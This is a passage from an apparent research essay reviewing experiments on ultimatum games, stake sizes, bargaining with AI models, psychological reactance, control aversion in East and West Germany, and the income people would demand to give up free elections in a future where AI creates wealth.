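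A random device has no intentions, but it also can't be blamed for passing over an alternative. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher therefore kept a human proposer in their 2003 experiment and varied his alternatives. He chose between two ways to split 10 points, one of which always gave him 8 and the responder 2. The other split varied across four versions of the game, and responders said whether they would refuse the 8/2 split in each version.

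| The proposer's other option | Share of responders who refused 2 points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 points each | 44% |
| 2 for himself, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| None, so he had no choice | 18% |
| 10 for himself, 0 for the responder | 9% |

Responders were far more likely to refuse the 2 points when the proposer could have offered an equal split. They were least likely to refuse when his only other option was to keep everything, which made 2 points the more generous choice. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't predict these differences, because it implies that anyone with an α above one third should refuse in all four versions and everyone else should accept in all four.

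The 18% who refused when the proposer had no choice could not have been punishing him for a greedy decision. They probably disliked the inequality, although a few may have been confused. The same responders considered all four versions, which may have drawn their attention to the alternatives and exaggerated the differences. But Blount also found a large effect of intentions, and her participants did not see those four versions.

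### Refusing when it hurts nobody else

Some people refuse even when refusing can't reduce inequality or punish anyone. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does, so only she loses money by refusing. Suppose he offers her £20 out of £100. She ends up £60 behind him if she accepts, and £80 behind with nothing if she refuses. Someone who dislikes inequality should therefore always accept.

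Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the standard one. The rate was similar in a private version, where the proposer never learned that the responder had refused, so these responders could not have been refusing to send him a message.

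One possible motive is pride. A low offer may imply that the responder matters less than the proposer, and taking the money may feel like agreeing. Yamagishi and colleagues put more weight on anger. They argued that an emotion that makes people refuse without considering what they lose can benefit them over time, because others learn not to exploit them. On that account, people refuse even in private because they still feel the anger when nobody is watching. The game can't show whether a responder refused out of pride or anger, and the two may be hard to tell apart outside the game as well.

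Other researchers have found fewer such refusals. In *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, responders refused some unfair offers in private, but significantly fewer than in public. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* found that responders very rarely refused when refusing could not hurt the proposer. The evidence as a whole suggests that most people who refuse want their refusal to affect the other player. A minority refuse anyway, but its size is uncertain.

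### When the sum is a year's income

Most of these experiments involved small sums, and someone who gives up £2 to make a point might not give up £20,000. Raising the stakes is expensive, and proposers often make too few low offers to show whether people would reject them. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) dealt with both problems in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*. They ran the game in villages in northeast India, where wages were low. They also wrote the proposers' instructions to encourage low offers, and 88% of the offers were below 30% of the sum being divided.

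The 916 villagers played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) puts this at 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The last column below gives the refusal rates for the villagers who had not earned money in an earlier task, as reported in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016).

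| Sum to divide | In hours of wages | What refusing a 20% offer would cost | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 | 19 minutes' wages | 46.4% |
| 200 rupees | 16 | 3.2 hours' wages | 36.0% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 | 32 hours' wages | 19.6% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 | 320 hours' wages | 0% |

Refusals fell even though proposers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose, which should have led to more refusals. The zero is less certain than it looks because, according to a blog summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), proposers made only 24 offers at the highest stakes, and responders refused one. If the true refusal rate were 10%, 24 offers would still produce no more than one refusal about 29% of the time. Nearly a fifth of villagers also refused when the sum was worth a month's wages. That was a smaller share than at 20 rupees, but each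 person who refused gave up far more.

People refuse a small share of a small sum more often than the same share of a large one because refusing costs more as the sum grows, while the satisfaction of refusing grows more slowly or not at all. Suppose a responder would give up at most £30 to avoid accepting a tenth of the money. She would refuse £1 out of £10 and £10 out of £100, but she would accept £100 out of £1,000. Matthew Rabin built this idea into a theory of fairness in 1993. As Karagözoğlu and Urhan explain it, a person can gain any amount of money but only limited satisfaction from treating others as they deserve.

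Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't explain why refusals become rarer as stakes grow. Its threshold for refusing depends only on the share offered, so a responder who refuses £3 out of £10 should also refuse £3 million out of £10 million. The formula could fit the Indian results only if α shrank as the stakes grew. Refusing unfair offers may also differ from keeping control in how it responds to stakes. When Bartling, Fehr and Herz doubled their stakes, the value people placed on control rose in proportion, though the stakes were still only a few euros.

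Most evidence from elsewhere also shows refusals becoming less common as the stakes rise. In Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth had players bargain over sums worth 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of wages. Responders refused 25.6% of offers below half at the lowest stakes, 16% at the middle ones and 13.6% at the highest, although the difference appeared only as players gained experience. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) used stakes of up to three times an average participant's monthly spending in Indonesia and found responders just as willing to refuse a given share. But her proposers became slightly more generous as the stakes rose, so she had few low offers to study. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report that in the version she published in 1999, responders did accept more often at higher stakes.

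In a meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer refusals when the sums were larger. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that stakes had almost no effect on the share proposers offered in the ultimatum game (0.02 standard deviations), but they did not analyse refusals. The two results are compatible because a proposer with a large sum to divide may expect the responder to accept a smaller share, but also has more to lose if the responder refuses.

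People claim to be much tougher when the money is imaginary. In a 1995 study by Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan, the smallest acceptable offer averaged 20% for sums of $10 to $100, 16.6% for an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5% for an imaginary $1 million. Taken literally, the last figure means turning down anything under $105,000. A few people with very high demands probably raised that average a lot, and refusing lost them no real money.

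How large a sum seems also depends on what a person already has. Richard Thaler suggested in 1988 that richer responders would hold out for more. A villager may badly need two months' wages, while someone with a secure fortune could refuse the same amount without changing how she lives. If Thaler is right, wealth could make people more willing to refuse an insulting offer, provided they kept the wealth after refusing. People whose whole income depended on accepting would be more like the villagers.

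### Offers from machines

If people refuse mainly to punish bad intentions, they should be more willing to take an unfair offer from a machine. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested this with 78 participants in Osaka, who bargained over 100 points worth 4,000 yen. Some faced another person and others GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. A responder who refused the opening offer could make a counter-offer, but her points were then worth only 40% as much. Refusing 40 points, for example, could not leave her richer even if she got all 100 in the next stage.

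Responders accepted 85.3% of opening offers below half from people and 86.0% from the AI. The AI's points went to nobody, so refusing the other 14% of its offers didn't punish anyone. Envy doesn't easily explain these refusals either, since a program has no use for money. As in the private impunity game, some people seem to turn down a bad deal no matter who offers it.

But the Osaka experiment tested only mild unfairness, because GPT-5.4 offered 40 points almost every time. Other models can offer much less. When Polachek and colleagues gave ten language models the proposers' instructions from the Indian study, the most common offer from one of them, DeepSeek-R1, was a single rupee.

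In a third version, the AI's points could determine what a human participant was paid, and acceptance rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to refuse when it would hurt another person. But they told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, not that somebody else's might. Some may have thought they could be paid the points of the AI they were facing, which would have given them a selfish reason to accept.

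Earlier studies of machine opponents don't show a consistent difference either. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes and Hanaki, 2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. According to Fu and colleagues, participants in a repeated game reported by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people, which is the opposite of what a theory based on intentions predicts.

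People's moral judgements of machines seem to depend on whether the person affected can respond. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how appropriate various choices were when a language model made them on somebody's behalf. They considered it just as appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model as from a person. When the recipient could not refuse, they judged a low offer from a model more harshly than the same offer from a person.

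It also matters who decides whether to refuse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports on several two-player games with 3,552 people. Players treated their partners less fairly when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions. Someone who lets a machine bargain for her may therefore get worse offers, at least if the other side knows.

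### The responder has a veto

The ultimatum game is weak evidence about what people without power would do, because the responder has some power. She can't choose the split, but the proposer knows she can stop him from getting anything.

The dictator game removes that veto. Proposers then give 28.3% on average, and 36% give nothing, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel that Larney and colleagues cite. When Robert Forsythe and colleagues had people divide $5 in both games, 65% of proposers offered at least half if the responder could refuse, but only 21% did if she couldn't. Much of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game therefore comes from caution about being refused. People can expect worse offers without a veto, so they have an instrumental reason to want one.

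A citizen who turns down an income from those in power is closer to a responder in the impunity game, because she loses the income while they carry on as before. Even in small-stakes experiments, most people in that position take the money.

Most responders object to being treated unfairly. They don't refuse just because somebody else set the terms, since those offered half of the money almost always accept, even though they had no more part in proposing the split than those offered a tenth. The experiments therefore suggest that a small share of a growing fortune could cause resentment, particularly if those in charge could easily have given more. They don't show that people would refuse a fair share because they had no say in setting it.

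The veto is also much stronger in a two-player game than in a society of millions. One responder can leave the proposer with nothing, whereas one citizen who refuses to cooperate barely affects a government. Workers have often solved this problem by striking together, which hurts those in charge because they need the work. If machines did most of the work, even a large strike might do little harm to those in charge.

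## When does losing control provoke resistance, and when do people adapt?

Participants who give up a decision in an experiment do so willingly, but people who lose their say at work or in politics often have no choice. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel they are losing a freedom get an urge to restore it, which he called reactance. Other psychologists have found that people sometimes come to approve of a restriction instead.

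### Brehm's theory

People feel reactance only about freedoms they believe they have. They must know about the freedom and feel able to use it, as Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues explain in *Don't Tread on Me* (2026). A worker who has never heard of anyone choosing their own hours should feel no reactance when her employer sets hers.

Brehm distinguished between removing a freedom, as a ban does, and threatening it, as any attempt to pressure someone does. Even a favour can be a threat if it comes with pressure to return it. He expected stronger reactance when the threat was more severe, when it affected a larger share of a person's freedoms, and when nothing else could meet the need that the lost freedom had met. Experiments support the first prediction. Researchers have rarely tested the other two, and the two studies that Rosenberg and colleagues cite on the share of freedoms have conflicting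 results.

People who feel reactance may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, or turn on whoever imposed the restriction. American college students under 21, for example, drank more after the legal drinking age rose to 21. The forbidden option also tends to become more attractive. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and colleagues, participants choosing a record as a gift wanted one of the records more after learning they couldn't have it.

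Camille Wortman and Brehm argued in 1975 that people who repeatedly fail to regain control eventually stop trying and feel defeated, a state that resembles learned helplessness. A population that seems to accept losing control may therefore have tried to regain it and given up.

### How strong is reactance?

Brehm thought reactance couldn't be measured directly, so early researchers inferred it from what people did or how much they wanted the forbidden option. Since 2005, many researchers have treated it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. In a typical experiment, participants read a health message in forceful ("you must") or gentle ("perhaps") language, then report how angry it made them and what they thought of it.

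Forceful language provokes more reactance than gentle language, but the effect is modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. A person who read the forceful message would report more reactance than a person who read the gentle one about 61% of the time. Angrier participants were also less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23). If forceful language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, these figures would imply a correlation of −0.05 between forceful language and persuasion. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. Its results also broadly fit Brehm's theory, but the effects varied considerably between studies.

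These messages didn't take anything away, because someone who reads that she must drink less can still drink as much as before. The meta-analyses therefore measure irritation at being told what to do, and people may react more strongly to an actual loss.

Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. In a 2024 study by Anna Soveri and colleagues, participants reported more reactance to a message that called COVID-19 vaccination mandatory than to one that called it voluntary, but only if they scored high on a questionnaire about how readily they react to threats to their freedom. Psychologists disagree about whether these questionnaires measure a lasting trait or just negative emotion.

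How secure people feel may also matter. Benjamin Rosenberg and Jason Siegel reported in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in participants who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Those who had felt uncertain reacted no worse to a controlling message than to a supportive one. If a guaranteed income makes people feel safe and certain, the rich but powerless might object to control more than people who are struggling. But the study concerned passing feelings, and a secure income may have a different effect.

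### Workers who give less when controlled

In a 2006 paper, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether people do less for someone who restricts them. An agent received 120 points and decided how many to give up for a principal, who got two points for each point given up. The principal could first impose a minimum. In the version with a minimum of 10, agents gave up 23 points on average when left free and 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. Most of those who reacted badly to the minimum felt that the principal distrusted them and was limiting their autonomy.

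A minimum forces selfish agents to give more, but it may also lead generous ones to give less, which is the hidden cost. Suppose four agents would freely give nothing and six would freely give 30 points each. With a minimum of 10, the principal gains 40 points from the first four. If all six generous agents respond by cutting their gifts to 20, the principal loses 60 points and ends up 20 worse off overall. If only three of them do, the principal loses 30 and ends up 10 better off.

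Later results were usually closer to the second case. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the experiment four times with 476 students. It largely confirmed that some agents give less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. In a further version, 228 participants received a flat fee whatever they did, and the loss outweighed the benefit. People may therefore resist control more in hypothetical situations than when their own money is at stake. But being generous also cost agents nothing in that version, so they had less reason to hold back when the principal left them free.

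In *Finding the Cost of Control*, Kessler and Leider (2013) studied when control backfires. Before learning who would be the agent, participants could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40 of 120 points, leaving both players with 80. In some versions one player could then impose a minimum of 4 points, and in others both players had to want the minimum.

Imposing the minimum left principals worse off only when all of the following were true:

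- The players had a shared expectation of generosity, such as an agreement to give 40 points.
- One side had imposed the minimum, and it restricted only the agent.
- The minimum was too low to force much effort.
- The agent did not impose minimums when he was the principal.

Principals did better with the minimum than without it when both players had asked for it. Similarly, students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment cooperated more under a fine they had voted for than under one a computer had imposed. The third condition is less reassuring because it means that a ruler who can compel a great deal has little to lose from resentment.

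Evidence from outside the laboratory is even weaker. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign that control backfired. Workers worked hardest when their rewards depended on what they did. But a worker can ignore a conditional reward, so it restricts her less than a compulsory minimum does.

### Restrictions that people can't avoid

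Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people resist a restriction that might still be avoided but rationalise one they believe is certain, convincing themselves that it is a good thing or that the lost freedom didn't matter much.

In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (p = 0.04), while those who thought it was merely likely viewed them less favourably (p = 0.06). Both differences appeared among frequent drivers but not among students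 who rarely drove.

Laurin and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the students had simply inferred that a law certain to pass was a better law. They told 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving, in either the United States or India. If certainty only made the law seem better, the country should not have mattered, but certainty affected participants' attitudes only when the ban applied to them. Those facing a certain American ban cared less about using a phone while driving than those reading about a certain Indian one (p < 0.001). Those facing an American ban that officials might still reject cared more, even when the chance of rejection was quite small (p = 0.005).

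The pattern was the same in both studies, but the first had only about 25 people per group and the second 32. Participants also responded within minutes of reading a few sentences about a minor freedom. Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise every restriction that was certain to take effect, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from now on.

Earlier research on reactance fits their proposal better than it first appears. Participants who couldn't have a record as a gift could still buy it in a shop. In the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that people in Miami, which had banned phosphate detergents, thought more highly of these products than people in Tampa did, where they were still legal. The ban was already in force, but Miami residents could drive to the next county and stock up.

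Laurin later found rationalisation outside the laboratory, in three field studies published in 2018. People rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's presidency in the United States more in the days just after each took effect than in the days just before. They had expected all three, so they seem to have rationalised more because the change had become real. These studies support the claim about rationalisation, but they did not compare restrictions that were certain with ones that were avoidable.

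People may also need to notice that they are losing a freedom, and be able to think about it, before they object. In experiments by Laurin, Kay and colleagues (*Response to restrictive policies*, 2013), participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, and also when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

The favourable reactions fit system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. They argued that people are motivated to see their society as fair and legitimate, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Jojanneke van der Toorn and colleagues applied the idea to powerlessness in 2015. In a representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. In experiments, making participants feel powerless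 led them to defend the social system and the government more.

If dependence has this effect, people who live on an income from those in power might come to think that their rulers deserve to rule. But the employee survey can't show whether the dependence came first, and brief exercises that make people feel powerless may not resemble years of powerlessness. There is also evidence against the broader claim that disadvantaged people are especially loyal to the system. Mark Brandt's 2013 analysis of surveys of more than 150,000 people found that low-status groups did not consistently see their society as more legitimate than high-status groups did.

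Rationalising and giving up can look alike from outside, since neither produces protest. But someone who has given up may later resist if she sees a chance of success, while someone who has come to believe in the arrangement may defend it.

### Losing power and never having had it

People often demand more to give up a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power* (Foster, Nagler and Thornton, 2021) tested whether this is true of power, using 128 students in Sydney. Everyone practised as both dictator and receiver in the dictator game, where the receiver has no veto. Each student then got one role at random for a final round. Dictators named the price at which they would swap roles, and receivers named the most they would pay to swap.

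Dictators asked for more than receivers would pay. In the group that started with A$12 each, Foster and colleagues estimated the gap at about A$4 to A$5 for students who had given nothing in the practice rounds, and less for more generous students.

A student's price reflects how much she expects to earn as dictator, as well as any liking for power. But Foster and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so dictators and receivers should have expected to earn about the same from being dictator, and money doesn't easily explain the gap between their prices. The students may have been reluctant to give up power in particular, or anything they had just received, since people show the same effect with mugs and chocolate bars. All the receivers had been dictators in the practice rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much people who have never had power would pay for it.

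Two well-known studies of elderly people tested how gaining or losing control affects health. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives, let them choose a plant to look after and asked which night they wanted to see a film. On the other floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for residents. These residents were given plants that the nurses watered, and were told which night they would see the film. After three weeks, ratings showed overall improvement in 93% of the first group and 21% of the second.

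Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. Rodin and Langer first reported this as a clear difference, but after they corrected a statistical error, it was only marginally significant. They had also assigned whole floors rather than individual residents to the two groups, so differences between the floors in staff or residents could explain some of the results.

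Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment with 40 residents of a retirement home. Students visited three groups over about two months. The first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, the second knew in advance when the visitor was coming, and the third received visits at unpredictable times. A fourth group had no visits. By the end, residents in the first two groups were healthier and happier than the rest. The visits then stopped. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up two to three and a half years later, and reported in 1978 that the first two groups had declined sharply while the other two had stayed stable.

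Many writers have cited this as evidence that taking control away does more harm than never granting it. But the second group, which had known when to expect the visits but never controlled them, declined as well. Perhaps both groups suffered from losing something they had come to look forward to. With about ten people in each group, a few illnesses could also have changed the result. If the harm was real, people suffered it without any reported protest, which fits Deci and Ryan's view that people can go without autonomy quietly and still be worse off.

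### Sudden, gradual and inherited loss

People are more likely to notice a sudden loss of political control than a gradual one, and after a sudden loss they would remember what they used to have. Both should encourage resistance, at least while the outcome is in doubt. If Laurin and colleagues are right, many people would accept the change once it looked permanent, so whoever had taken control would benefit from making it look permanent as soon as possible. The main uncertainty is whether people would rationalise the loss of free elections as readily as a lower speed limit, or would find it as unacceptable as having the state arrange their marriages.

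A gradual loss of control, which some writers on AI think more likely than a sudden one, could provoke either less resistance or more. Each step might be too small to notice. People might also stop using a freedom before they lost it, and the students who rarely drove did not react to a new speed limit, whether it was certain or not. Citizens who seldom vote may likewise not react to losing the vote. On the other hand, after each step people could still hope to prevent the next one, and Laurin and colleagues' participants resisted restrictions that they might still avoid. Each of their experiments involved a single restriction, so they can't show which effect would be stronger over a long series.

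The best evidence on inherited loss of control comes from Germany, where the communist government in the east surveilled people and demanded conformity until 1989. In *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report an online experiment they ran in 2011 with 721 working Germans. In a game similar to Falk and Kosfeld's, agents chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and the principal could require a minimum of 2 or 3.

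Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer measured aversion to the stricter minimum as an agent's effort under it minus her effort when free, counting any free effort below 3 as 3. An agent who gave 7 when free and 3 under the minimum scored −4. One who gave 1 when free and 3 under the minimum scored 0, because she had only done what the rule required. The averages below cover people who had always lived in the same part of the country.

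| Group | Effort when free | Effort with a minimum of 3 | Reaction to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germans born before 1980 | 3.58 | 4.50 | +0.07 |
| West Germans born before 1980 | 3.86 | 3.79 | −0.82 |
| East Germans born in the 1980s | 3.33 | 3.63 | −0.44 |
| West Germans born in the 1980s | 3.07 | 3.57 | −0.47 |

Older West Germans reacted badly to being controlled, but older East Germans on average did not (p = 0.002 for the difference). Younger East and West Germans reacted almost identically. Living under coercion therefore seems to have made people less averse to being controlled, even two decades after it ended, but older East Germans did not pass this attitude on to their children, who grew up in a free society.

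The older groups were small, with 47 agents in the east and 73 in the west at the start, and many had dropped out by the tenth round. Only four participants in the whole experiment received any money. Still, a separate survey of 4,799 Germans that Schmelz published in 2021 is consistent with the result. Many respondents supported measures against COVID-19 less if the government would enforce them, but this was less common among people who had grown up in East Germany.

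This suggests that if people lost their say permanently, later generations would object less than the one that lost it. Those generations would not have the free institutions that the younger East Germans grew up with. They might also never see political control as a freedom they had, in which case Brehm's theory predicts no reactance.

Although East Germans minded control less, hundreds of thousands of them joined the protests that helped to bring down their government in the autumn of 1989. Many had lived under it all their lives. The economist Timur Kuran argued that that year's revolutions surprised almost everyone because people had hidden their opposition until they saw others showing theirs. Fear of the authorities can hardly explain how older East Germans behaved in an anonymous game in 2011, so they had probably become more used to being controlled. But people can get used to a boss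 who sets a minimum and still want to be rid of a government, particularly if they can see that their neighbours live differently, as East Germans could on West German television.

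## How much income would people want in exchange for free elections?

The East Germans who protested in 1989 demanded free elections, but many also wanted West German living standards, so their protests don't show how much they valued each. Conjoint experiments can measure the two separately because participants choose between hypothetical societies in which income and elections vary independently.

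### Prices in Brazil, France and the United States

In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. Some societies chose their national government through free elections, and others had no free elections. The societies also differed in the respondent's own income, the average income, inequality, public health care, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

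Adserà and colleagues defined the price of elections as the extra income that would make up for not having them:

price = (effect of free elections on the rating ÷ effect of one extra average income on the rating) × 100%.

To give up free elections, people would want their income to rise by 168% in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States. An American on the average income would therefore want a little over three times as much money.

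Nobody in the experiment saw an offer of that size. The incomes shown ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so the two societies in a pair differed by at most 45% of the average income. The American price is nearly five times that gap. Adserà and colleagues calculated it by assuming that each extra dollar matters as much as the last. If extra money matters less as people get richer, the true price is higher. But respondents may have ignored income because it varied so little, which would make the estimate too high.

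Americans also seemed to value free elections more when they chose between societies than when they rated them. Free elections raised the share who picked a society by more than 50 percentage points, while extra income equal to the average income would have raised it by only about 10. This implies that they valued free elections at around 500% of the average income.

These are averages, and not everyone valued elections. Adserà and colleagues estimated each person's preferences separately, then simulated a vote between two societies that differed only in whether they had elections. About 75% preferred the one with elections. For a majority to prefer the one without, people's incomes there had to be about 400% higher in Brazil and France and about 500% higher in the United States, with the whole country getting richer too. More people preferred the society without elections if it also had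 other advantages. In France, public health care and rewards for effort were enough for a slight majority to prefer it, provided the society with elections had neither.

The simulations are less reliable than the averages because they are based on only 14 ratings per person. The same method implies that about 40% of French respondents would dislike living in a richer country even if they became richer themselves. Some people may feel that way, but a figure this high suggests a lot of error in the individual estimates. That error probably also exaggerates the number of people who are indifferent or hostile to elections.

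### Eight countries and a wider range of incomes

*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports a larger experiment that the same researchers ran in eight countries in 2025. They surveyed about 2,000 people in most countries, but 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore. Respondents judged eight pairs of societies, which also differed in how often people were afraid to walk alone at night. Incomes ranged from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the country's actual average, so respondents saw gaps as large as most of the estimated prices, unlike in the earlier experiment.

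The table gives the price of elections as a percentage of the average income in each country.

| Country | Rise in the share choosing a society if it has elections (points) | Price, from choices | Price, from ratings | Price, from the first choice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 48.0 | 196% | 186% | 237% |
| United States | 26.2 | 125% | 110% | 216% |
| Mexico | 28.8 | 104% | 96% | 254% |
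| South Africa | 23.5 | 96% | 70% | 154% |
| Philippines | 18.5 | 78% | 62% | 302% |
| India (cities) | 9.9 | 58% | 61% | 145% |
| Singapore | 14.6 | 43% | 49% | 114% |
| China (cities) | 8.9 | 26% | 31% | 52% |

The paper's abstract puts the American price at twice the average income, but none of the estimates from the full data is that high.

Choices and ratings give similar prices, and both put Argentina far above China. But no single figure should be taken literally. When Adserà and colleagues used only the first pair each person saw (last column), the price from choices was higher in all eight countries, mostly because income had less influence on that first choice. People may have got better at weighing the income figures with practice, or they may have got tired and started picking the society with the higher income. The first-pair estimates are also much less precise. The Philippine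 figure of 302%, for example, has a margin of error of about 300 percentage points.

The United States is the only country in both studies, and the price Americans put on free elections, estimated from their ratings, fell from 219% to 110%. Americans may have become less attached to elections between the surveys, in 2021–22 and 2025. But the researchers also added safety to the list of features and made income vary much more, and either change could have drawn respondents' attention away from elections.

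The differences between countries are harder to attribute to method, because everyone in the 2025 experiment did the same task. Adserà and colleagues could explain much of the variation in how individuals valued elections, and the country people lived in accounted for 54% of that explained variation. Country accounted for 28% of the explained variation in how they valued income and 30% in how they valued safety. *Trading Democracy for Governance* (2021), a separate analysis of surveys from 72 societies, found a similar pattern. People in Asia and North Africa were the most willing to trade democratic principles for practical gains, and people in the United States and Latin America were the least willing.

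People in China may have put a low price on free elections because they have never had competitive ones and so don't miss them. Some may also have been wary of favouring elections in a survey. Neither explanation works for India, which has held national elections since the early 1950s. The price there may have been low partly because some Indians thought their fellow citizens weren't ready for democracy. Across the eight countries as a whole, people with that belief valued elections less.

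The prices also mix the intrinsic and instrumental value of political control. Adserà and colleagues argue that the prices mostly reflect "intrinsic" support, because the experiment separately varied income, health care and other things that elections might bring. But they count holding governments accountable as an intrinsic reason, although it is largely a means of getting better decisions. Respondents may also have doubted that an unelected government would keep its promises about income and health care.

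### Why the price rises as people get richer

In the 2025 experiment, raising a respondent's income from half the national average to the full average increased a society's rating by about half a point. Raising it from 2 to 2.5 times the average made hardly any difference. But elections mattered about as much when the offered income was high as when it was low.

Together these results mean that richer people will demand more money for giving up elections, even if they care about them no more than anyone else. Suppose a person's satisfaction is u(y) + e, where y is her income, u(y) is what that income is worth to her and e is what free elections add. The extra income m that would exactly compensate her for losing elections satisfies

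u(y + m) − u(y) = e.

When m is small, it is roughly e ÷ u′(y), where u′(y) is the satisfaction she gets from one more pound. As her income rises, u′(y) falls, so m rises even though e hasn't changed.

Adserà and colleagues found that when the societies offered below-average incomes, people in most countries would want roughly 20–50% of the average income to give up free elections. When the societies offered above-average incomes, people would want roughly 50–100%.

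Whether a large enough sum could always buy people out depends on the shape of u. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, u(y) = a·ln(y), so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. The equation then becomes

(y + m) ÷ y = exp(e ÷ a).

Her current income doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so she always wants the same multiple of it. If she would give up elections for double her income when she earns £30,000, she would also do so when she earns £3 million. The sum is a hundred times larger, but someone rich enough could still pay it.

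Now suppose there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring. A simple example is u(y) = −b ÷ y, which approaches zero as income rises but never reaches it. Extra money can then only add less than b ÷ y to her satisfaction, an amount that shrinks as she gets richer. Once b ÷ y is no greater than e, no sum can compensate her.

The table compares the two assumptions for a person who would accept double her income if she earned £30,000.

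| Her income with elections | Income she would want without them, if satisfaction is logarithmic | Income she would want without them, if satisfaction has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| £45,000 | £90,000 | £180,000 |
| £60,000 | £120,000 | No sum is enough |

The experiment can't settle which assumption is closer to the truth. The above-average incomes were a little over twice the below-average ones, so under the logarithmic assumption the price should have been two to three times as high at the higher incomes. It was about twice as high in the Philippines and four times as high in Singapore. Ratings hardly rose once income passed twice the average, which looks more like a limit. But the rating scale stopped at 10, so a society that already had most of the good features had little room to score higher. Participants also weren't shown incomes of ten or a hundred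 times the average.

The flattening suggests that some of the prices in the eight-country table are too low, because they were calculated as if every extra dollar were equally valuable. Across all eight countries, moving from the middle of the income range to the top raised the chance that respondents would choose a society by about 20 points. Elections raised that chance by more in Argentina, Mexico, the United States and, narrowly, South Africa. So for a typical person on a middle income in those countries, perhaps none of the incomes in the experiment would have made up for the loss of elections. In China, where elections added only 9 points, a much smaller rise in income would have been enough.

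If satisfaction has a limit, the timing of the exchange also matters. On £30,000, the person in the table would accept £1 million a year without elections, because the money would add nearly twice as much satisfaction as the elections do. Once she had the £1 million, she would accept as little as about £57,000 a year to get elections back. On the logarithmic assumption, she would give up half her income to get them back. Under either assumption, people could accept the exchange while poor and want to reverse it once rich, when they would no longer have a vote.

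### If people would be rich either way

These prices apply only if people have to give up elections to get the money. If AI made a society rich whether or not it held elections, people wouldn't have to choose between money and elections.

Let Y₁ be a person's future income with elections and Y₀ her future income without them. She prefers the future without elections only if

u(Y₀) − u(Y₁) > e.

If the two incomes are equal, the left-hand side is zero. Anyone who values elections at all will then prefer to have them, whether both incomes are £30,000 or £30 million, and whatever her income is today.

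Suppose that AI raises the income of the person who would give up elections for double her income from £30,000 to £300,000. If she would have the £300,000 with or without elections, none of the extra £270,000 is payment for giving them up, even though it is nine times the £30,000 she would have wanted before. On the logarithmic assumption, she would still want double, so a government would have to offer her £600,000 to make her prefer life without elections. If scrapping elections made the economy only 10% more productive, the government could offer her £330,000.

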